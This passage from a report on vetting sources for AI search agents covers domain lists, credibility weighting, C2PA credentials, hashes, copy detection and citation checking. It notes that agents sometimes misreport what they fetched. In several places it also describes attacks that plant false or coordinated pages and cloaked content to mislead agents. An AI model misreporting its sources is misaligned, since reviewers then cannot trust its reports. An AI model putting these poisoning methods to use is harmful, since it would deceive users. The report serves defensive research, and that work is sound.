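The most realistic test comes from Iceland, where a university service planned to answer the public's questions before a 2026 referendum on resuming talks to join the EU. Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services*, had a system built on Google's Gemini models answer 287 questions twice, once from about 670 vetted articles and once from the open web. For the web answers, they listed preferred domains in the prompt and instructed the model to avoid blogs, opinion columns and partisan sites.

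Five experts reviewed a sample of the answers. They flagged at least one source in 65 of the 187 web answers in the sample (35%), almost always as untrustworthy or irrelevant. They flagged the vetted articles far less often, and only for being out of date, because nobody had updated the collection since 2013. The model also declined more questions when it had only those articles. Web answers that were better written and more relevant were no more likely to have sound sources, so an ordinary reader would have had little chance of spotting the bad sources.

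In a separate comparison, Einarsson and colleagues found that adding the list of preferred domains to the prompt raised the share of citations to those domains from 12% to 21%. About four in five citations still went to other sites, so a developer who needs the agent to use particular sources has to enforce the list in software.

*Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) also favours vetted material over open search, even for reasoning models. But giving a model a small, relevant collection is a much bigger change than removing bad sites from a web search, so the result doesn't show how well a blocklist would work.

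Credibility weighting is a milder approach that keeps every page but changes the order. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, multiplied each page's relevance by a weight for its type of source:

score(q, d) = sim(q, d) × λ(s)

Here sim(q, d) measures how closely document d matches query q, and λ(s) is the weight for source type s. Suppose a blog post has a relevance of 0.8 and a weight of 0.5, while a health agency's page has a relevance of 0.6 and a weight of 0.9. The blog post scores 0.40 and the agency's page scores 0.54, so the agency's page ranks first.

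In a collection of 120 health documents, ranking by source rating raised the average number of suitable documents in the top five from 2.4 to 3.6. The test was made easier by the reliable source-type label on each document, and it measured only the ranking, not the answers. *ReliableRAG* (2026) treats a similar arrangement, with fixed scores of 10 for Wikipedia documents and 1 for false ones, as an upper bound on what weighting can achieve.

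Ranking a bad page lower may do nothing if the agent still reads it. When Zhu and colleagues placed false documents at the front of the search results, agents adopted the false conclusion in 66.2% of reports, compared with 65.5% when the documents were spread out and 64.5% when they were at the back. Weighting sources is therefore likely to help mainly when it removes a bad page from the list the model receives.

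A developer can also show the model each page's source and let it weigh them. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) found that models prefer more credible sources when documents conflict. But repeating the less credible claim could reverse that preference, which fits the success of false agreement in SearchGEO. Instructions in the prompt did not fix this well enough. Additional training made the models less sensitive to repetition while keeping their preference for credible sources.

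None of these experiments compares the accuracy of answers from the same live search run with and without a domain list. That test would be straightforward, and it is the one developers most need.

### What a filter removes

Suppose an agent's searches return 1,000 pages, of which 50 are bad. A filter that catches 90% of the bad pages and wrongly rejects 10% of the good ones would remove 45 bad pages and 95 good ones, leaving 5 bad pages among the remaining 860.

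The table compares this standard setting with a lenient one and a strict one. The lenient setting catches 60% of bad pages and rejects 2% of good ones, while the strict setting catches 98% and rejects 40%.

| Bad pages per 1,000 | Setting | Bad pages removed | Good pages removed | Bad pages left | Bad share of remaining pages (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 9 | 99 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 50 | Standard | 45 | 95 | 5 | 0.6 |
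| 200 | Standard | 180 | 80 | 20 | 2.7 |
| 50 | Lenient | 30 | 19 | 20 | 2.1 |
| 50 | Strict | 49 | 380 | 1 | 0.2 |

When bad pages are rare, most of the pages the filter removes are good, as with the detectors of hidden instructions. It discards eleven good pages for each bad one when 10 pages in 1,000 are bad, but fewer than one good page for each bad one when 200 in 1,000 are bad.

Whether losing good pages matters depends on the question. If an answer uses ten of the remaining pages, chosen at random, the chance that at least one is bad falls from 40% without a filter to 19% with the lenient setting, 6% with the standard one and 2% with the strict one. For a common medical question, with hundreds of good pages that agree, the user loses almost nothing with the strict setting. If only one page has the answer, the strict setting discards it 40% of the time and the lenient one 2% of the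 time. Planted pages are also most successful on such questions, so the lenient setting is riskiest for the same questions where the agent most needs it.

A filter's results also depend on which pages count as bad. In Grossman and colleagues' questions about politicians, 0.6% of Gemini's sources were rated low for credibility. If only those counted as bad, the standard filter would remove about eighteen good pages for each bad one. If medium-rated sources also counted, the bad share would be 15% and the filter would remove more bad pages than good. But it would probably make more mistakes, because medium-rated sites are harder to judge. *The Synthetic Web* (2026), a test of agents on an invented internet, left such sites out after models struggled to tell them from better and worse ones.

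A domain list also makes the same mistakes every time, rather than at random as in the example. If an allowlist omits a local newspaper, it blocks all of that newspaper's pages, including the only report on the bridge. Attackers can exploit this consistency by publishing on a site that the list accepts, so a filter that catches 90% of ordinary bad pages might catch almost none of theirs.

### When the domain is the wrong unit

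A respected news site can run paid articles, and a popular forum can contain planted comments. A site-wide rating makes these texts look as credible as the best content on the site.

Blocking a whole site can also keep out its useful pages. OpenAI's sample code for a question about a diabetes drug allows five medical sites and blocks Reddit, Quora and Wikipedia, though the blocklist seems redundant because the allowlist already excludes every other site. The blocked sites may be poor places to look up a dose, but Reddit may have the best account of what taking the drug is like.

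Grossman and colleagues describe a case in which a single post seems to have influenced an AI Overview more than any site's reputation did. Hours before Jake Paul boxed Anthony Joshua, the overview named Paul as the winner. It cited several sources, but the only one that said he had won was a Facebook post from a satirical sports account. Blocking Facebook would have removed that post, but also the pages of official bodies and local groups that publish nowhere else.

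Lists and ratings can work better when they cover part of a site instead of the whole domain, if the site's structure allows it. *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (2026) describes a tool that rates individual social media accounts, such as the BBC's account on X, rather than all of x.com. Anthropic's path entries could exclude a newspaper's sponsored section if the publisher keeps paid articles under one path, but they would not help if the ferry company's advertorial sat among the news articles.

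An unknown domain can also hold the best evidence. Suppose the engineers who inspected the Mill Street Bridge publish their report on their firm's small website, and the newspaper summarises it. If only the newspaper has a rating, a filter that requires one keeps the summary and discards the report. *Evaluation Sheet for Deep Research* (2025) found that Google's and OpenAI's research tools already relied mostly on survey papers and summaries instead of original sources, though it examined only a few reports. A strict rating filter could increase that reliance.

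### Who loses from a central list

Small, new and non-English sites are the least likely to have a rating, so any rule that treats unrated sites as untrustworthy penalises them, however good their work. A site that agents never cite may also attract fewer readers and so less attention from reviewers, which makes it less likely to get a rating.

List makers also have to settle political disputes. *NewsBench* (2026), a test of AI answers about the news, labels some outlets' editorial independence as compromised by state control. Its examples put Al Jazeera beside Russia's RT and China's Xinhua, a grouping that many journalists would reject. In the Icelandic study, the list of preferred domains came from a referendum fact-checking site built by a doctoral student. The site was open about its methods, but few users of a government-funded service would have known that the site was influencing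 the answers. Einarsson and colleagues are wary of restricting sources because curation by a public body can limit access to information.

Defenders of lists can reply that an unfiltered search is selective too, and harder to inspect. None of the system's 287 Icelandic web answers cited RÚV, the public broadcaster and the country's most widely used news source. An allowlist could have included it. People can also read a published list, question an entry and ask for a correction, which they can't do with a search company's private ranking. The ratings don't have to come from a few experts, either. *Friends as Sensors* cites evidence that ordinary people's ratings of sources, taken together, track the judgments of professional fact-checkers.

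The reply works only if the list is public, includes reasons and allows appeals. It doesn't solve the problem of coverage. Grossman and colleagues suggest that AI companies fund independent reviews of niche sites. This would help, but thousands of domains are cited only once, so most would wait a long time for a review.

In the meantime, a developer can give unrated sites a middling weight instead of zero. In the ranking formula above, an unrated engineering firm with a weight of 0.5 could still reach the top five if its report matched the question closely. But an attacker's new domain would get the same weight. Einarsson and colleagues also mention letting users choose the domains for each question. That avoids imposing one list on everyone, but it helps most when users already know which sites to trust.

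## What can a provenance check establish?

*Provenance* is the record of how one text reached an answer, unlike a credibility rating, which describes a whole site. The term covers four questions, and each needs its own tool.

| Question | Tool | What the tool can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Who served this text? | Encrypted connection, signed credentials | Whether the sender is honest |
| Has it changed since? | Saved copy and hash | Whether the original text was correct |
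| Where did its claims first appear? | Citation tracing, copy detection, ownership, dates | Secret coordination between sources that don't copy each other |
| Which sentence of the answer rests on it? | Claim-by-claim attribution | Whether the supporting passage is true |

### Who served the text

When an agent opens an https address, the server presents a *certificate*, in which a recognised authority confirms that the server's operator controls the domain. Encryption then stops anyone along the way from altering the page unnoticed. If the article about the Mill Street Bridge arrives over such a connection, it came from whoever runs the newspaper's domain or from a company that delivers pages for them.

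A site with a valid certificate may not belong to the newspaper whose name it uses. Someone who buys an expired domain can get a valid certificate for it, and a fraudster can get one for a domain that differs from the newspaper's by one letter. The certificate is also the same for a reporter's story, an advertorial and a reader's comment on the same site.

The agent can't prove to anyone else what the newspaper sent. Both ends of the connection hold the keys that protect the page, so the agent's operator could forge a log of it.

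### Signed credentials for text

A signature attached to the text itself would avoid that problem, because anyone could check it later. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which builds on projects by Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. C2PA's *Content Credentials* explains that software collects statements about a file's origin and history into a signed package called a *manifest*.

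C2PA designed the system mainly for images, audio and video, but version 2.4 also covers text. Encypher's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors* describes three methods:

- **Web pages:** the page's header contains the manifest or a link to it.
- **Structured text, such as source code:** a comment or an opening block contains the manifest or its address.
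- **Plain text:** invisible characters at the end of the text encode the manifest.

Extraction tools usually discard a page's header, so an agent's software would have to check a credential stored there before extracting the text. A credential encoded in invisible characters survives copying and pasting, but a filter that deletes those characters to block hidden instructions would delete the credential too. Constable and Hadley (2026), in *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text*, also object that this method breaks the rules of Unicode, the standard for digital characters. They suggest that C2PA may have hurried because the EU's AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated text in machine-readable form.

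Credentials are most common on images. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that some cameras, Adobe's software and image generators attach them, but screenshots and most uploads remove them. In October 2026, the UK government was still trialling them on some of its content, according to Government Communications' *Content Credentials*. Nobody seems to have published a count of web pages with credentials for their text. For now, an agent can learn almost nothing from a missing credential.

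A valid credential doesn't show that the content is true. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) finds only two security guarantees in the specification. A checker can detect both tampering with the credential and changes to the parts of the file that the signature covers. The ferry company could therefore sign its advertorial and pass every check.

### Saved copies and hashes

A *hash* is a short code computed from a text. Changing a single character produces a different code, and with a modern method such as SHA-256, nobody can in practice construct a second text with the same code. If an agent records the hash of what it read, a reviewer can later test whether a saved copy is identical. The agent also has to save the text, because the text can't be recovered from the hash. *MisleadQA* (2026), a test of how models handle misleading context, similarly records each source's location,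 revision and archived-file hash where available.

Hashes are less useful for comparing a saved page with the live one, because a new advertisement or timestamp changes the hash. A reviewer learns more by looking in the live page for the passage the answer relied on.

An agent's operator could also alter the saved text and compute a new hash. One safeguard is a *trusted time-stamp*, in which an outside service signs the hash together with the time. C2PA's guidance calls this "proof of existence" because it shows that the text existed by then, though not that the newspaper published it. A copy in the Wayback Machine is better evidence of what the newspaper published. But the archive's crawler may have received a different page from the one the agent received, and it can't save text that a server-side paywall withholds.

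### Where a claim first appeared

Suppose the newspaper, a radio station and a blog all report that the bridge will reopen on Saturday. If all three took the date from the same city press release, the agent has three pages but only one source.

*Stored Is Not Supported* (2026) gives an exact definition of independence. It traces each report back to its *roots*, the sources that took the information from nowhere else in the record. If R(u) and R(v) are the acceptable roots of reports u and v, the reports are independent when:

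R(u) ≠ ∅, R(v) ≠ ∅ and R(u) ∩ R(v) = ∅

Each report has at least one acceptable root, and the reports have none in common. Under this strict rule, if the newspaper used the press release and also interviewed an engineer, it still shares a root with the radio station, even though the interview adds evidence.

An agent seldom receives a complete record of who copied whom, so it has to work from clues:

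| Clue | What it can reveal | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Links, quotations and agency credits | The source a report names | Editors remove them, or the report never had them |
| Near-duplicate text | Reprints and lightly edited copies | Rewriting hides the copying |
| Few new names or figures | A rewrite of one article | The writer adds details, real or invented |
| Shared ownership | Articles passed between one company's titles | Owners can hide behind other companies |
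| Publication order | Which report could have copied which | Dates can be missing, changed or false |

*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) measured copying in the news by comparing 200,000 English-language articles from 2017 to 2019. Software split the start of each article into overlapping five-word sequences and linked articles from different outlets that shared enough of them. By this measure, 18.9% of the articles had a near-copy at another outlet. The true share is probably higher, because the sample covered only about 28% of the collection and would have missed many copies in the rest.

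In a sample of 150 linked pairs, 52 were the same news-agency story, 40 came from outlets with the same owner, 22 were syndicated and 8 reproduced a press release. Another 27 were false matches, caused by shared boilerplate such as log-in notices. Removing lines that appeared in at least 20 articles eliminated most of these errors.

The software linked 92% of reprints that the researchers had edited as a newspaper might, but none of the 600 rewrites by three language models. For rewrites, Metales and colleagues used a measure of novelty:

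N(r | o) = |E(r) \ E(o)| / |E(r)|

Here E(r) is the set of names, dates, figures and quotations in the later report, and E(o) is the same set for the earlier one. N is the share of the later report's items that are missing from the earlier one. If a rewritten bridge article has ten such items and eight were in the original, N is 0.2. The test treats any report with N below 0.4 as a copy.

The test caught 81% to 91% of the rewrites, depending on the model that wrote them, and wrongly flagged only 1 of 100 independent reports. It caught 74% when the rewriting model added invented details. In human journalism, it recognised only 17% of reports that shared a source, because reporters who rework a press release usually add new facts.

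Even a good detector can miss one of an attacker's copies, which then appears to be a second source. If the detector has a 92% chance of detecting each of ten copies and its errors are independent, it has about a 57% chance (1 − 0.92¹⁰) of missing at least one. In a small test with ten rewrites of each of 20 articles, the novelty test's misses clustered on a few articles, so fewer articles had at least one miss than the formula predicts.

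### Do models notice a shared origin?

*LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) tested whether 12 models treat repetition as confirmation. Each model received sets of five pages about invented subjects. All five pages in a set ultimately relied on the same weak source, such as an anonymous forum post whose writer admitted to guessing. Seven models presented the source's claim as established in 29% to 96% of the 100 cases, and the other five did so in at most 5%.

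Some of those five were responding to the source's admission, not to the pattern of citations. Jiao and colleagues therefore wrote all the pages in the same neutral style and changed only which page cited which. Each model answered 100 cases where the pages shared one origin and 100 where they had two independent ones. These are the results for eight of the models:

| Model | Called the claim established, one origin (%) | Called it established, two origins (%) |
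|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 93 |
| o3 | 12 | 71 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53 | 62 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68 | 75 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98 | 98 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 100 |

Of the 12 models, only GPT-5.5, o3 and Claude Opus changed their answers decisively. The neutral version is closer to an attack, since someone who plants a false page is unlikely to say there that the content is a guess.

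A model may also recognise the shared origin and then lose that information. When asked directly, GPT-4o identified 97 of the 100 weak origins. When it had to answer from its own summary of the pages, it called the claim established in 76 cases. Adding its own label to the summary reduced this to 3. With correct labels from Claude Opus, four cheaper models made no such errors in 400 answers and accepted all 384 well-supported claims. They followed incorrect labels almost as often, so the method depends on the model that writes the labels.

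A system can also remove the copies instead of labelling them. Metales and colleagues inserted invented claims into real articles and had a small model, phi4, judge whether each claim was true. Phi4 received either every report or just one from each group of detected copies.

| How the false claim spread | Accepted with all reports (%) | Accepted with copies removed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Reprints | 57 | 9 |
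| Rewrites | 67 | 14 |
| Rewrites with invented details | 67 | 34 |
| Two coordinated sources that don't copy each other | 62 | 61 |

Phi4 also accepted 2.4 percentage points fewer true claims. The result for reprints looks somewhat better than it should, because the same software had found those groups of articles. The last row is the most worrying for search agents. SearchGEO's "false agreement" attack used three pages that did not mention each other, so copy detection would probably not have stopped it.

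*Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (Zhao, Hao and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that reads the question, the retrieved pages and the answer. It checks whether the citations support the main claim, whether they trace back to at least two independent sources, and whether the answer deals properly with any conflict between them. Its four-billion-parameter version gave the right overall grade on 83.9% of 1,160 test cases. That score combines up to six checks, so it doesn't show how accurately the model judges independence.

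Zhao and colleagues also examined 256 answers from Yuanbao, Tencent's search assistant. All had passed a check of the final answer, yet 33.2% cited several pages that traced back to the same original source. Such an answer can still be correct, but its list of links makes it look better supported than it is.

### Which sentence rests on which passage

*Claim-by-claim attribution* splits the answer into separate claims. For each one, the checker finds the most relevant passage in the cited page and decides whether it supports the claim. *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for research reports, instructs its checker to record citation support separately from truth. A claim can be true even if the cited page never mentions it. *CompareDR* also instructs the checker not to count a failed fetch as a contradiction.

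The largest recent test suggests that links are far more reliable than the claims beside them. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, had 14 models write cited answers to 130 research questions. For the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% led to a relevant page, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the cited claims.

As the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150, allowing the models to search more, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. Onweller and colleagues suggest that the models had too much material to keep track of.

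These figures look much worse than the 11% of claims found unsupported in the study of Google's AI Overviews, probably in part because the methods differ. That study accepted a claim if any cited page supported it, while Onweller and colleagues tested each citation separately. They also applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, so they may have tested some pages against claims the citations weren't meant to support.

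Models make most of these judgments, and several studies have compared their judgments with people's. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) used medical claims with word-for-word quotations, and *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) used claims from AI search answers. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) asked researchers to check long answers. *GANDR* (2026) and *LegalCiteTrust* (2026) examined legal writing.

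| Study | Human-checked sample | Agreement between model and people |
|---|---|---|
| *Verifiable by Construction* | 70 claims with quotations | 89% and 91% with two annotators |
| *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* | 203 claims | 80% to 95%, depending on the model and annotator |
| *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* | 80 claims | 69% on full support, 75% on individual citations |
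| *GANDR* | 131 legal claims | 46% across four labels |
| *LegalCiteTrust* | Sampled citations in Chinese legal reports | Kappa of 0.82, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect |

Checkers seem to do best when the answer includes the exact quotation, because they don't have to find the passage. In the test that included quotations, the model agreed with people about as often as the two annotators agreed with each other. The legal result in *GANDR* is poor even though it covers only claims on which both annotators agreed. The model and the annotators often both labelled a claim as under-supported in some way, but chose different labels for the problem.

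Models also differ in whether they are more lenient or stricter than people. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, 85% of the disagreements were cases where the model accepted a claim that people did not consider fully supported. In *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (2026), the model was stricter than people. A developer therefore has to compare a checker with human judgments on the kind of text it will check.

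Numbers need particular care. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) examined figures in papers written by AI research agents. A simple search for the same number accepted 87% to 95% of the figures that had the wrong source or none. In a held-out sample, a stricter checker was right about 95% of the figures it approved, but it approved only 34% of those it should have. The stricter checker could safely clear some figures, but people would still have to check the rest.

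Splitting the answer can also introduce errors. If the software drops a claim, nobody checks it, and *GANDR*'s human review could not detect such omissions. Systems with several agents add further steps, because the model that writes the report may have read only another model's notes. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026), annotators therefore compare each sentence with the plan, the research notes and the list of verified sources.

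### A fetch record for one citation

Suppose an agent tells its user that the Mill Street Bridge will stay closed until spring and cites the local newspaper. Its software could keep this record:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Sentence in the answer | The Mill Street Bridge will stay closed until spring. |
| Address requested | courier.example/news/mill-street-bridge |
| Final URL | courier.example/2026/11/mill-street-bridge |
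| Time | 30 November 2026, 09:14 UTC |
| Client | Static fetch under the agent's own name, not logged in |
| Status code and outcome type | 200, partial content |
| Text received | 64 words, ending in a log-in prompt |
| SHA-256 hash of the saved text | 7c1e…b93a (shortened) |
| Passage relied on | "Drivers should expect a detour until spring." |

The fetch software should fill in everything except the sentence and the passage, because agents sometimes misreport what they received. It should also confirm that the passage appears word for word in the saved text.

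This record shows that the agent read a teaser, not the article. The outcome type could be wrong, since automatic checks probably miss many teasers, but the length and the log-in prompt would still be clues. A smaller problem is that the passage mentions a detour, not a closure, so a strict checker might call the sentence only partly supported.

In this example, an agent reports a bridge closure from a newspaper article, and its software saves the article's text and final URL. If the newspaper later changes the article to say that the bridge reopens on Saturday, a reviewer can check the saved text and confirm that the agent didn't invent the closure. The final URL is on the newspaper's site. If the redirects had ended at ferry-deals.example, the software could have flagged the change of host before the agent answered.

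Cloaking would not show up in this record unless the software also saved a copy of the page fetched as an ordinary browser. The record also doesn't show whether two cited articles share an origin. Jiao and colleagues include the number of independent sources in their released record format, but a person or program has to work out that number first.

A false claim published by its real author would pass every check. Suppose RiverHop's maker writes on its own site that the app cuts ten minutes from the detour, and the agent repeats this with a link. The host is right, the hash matches, and the passage supports the agent's sentence. The record proves that the company made the claim, but the user would need an independent test of the app to find out whether it is true.
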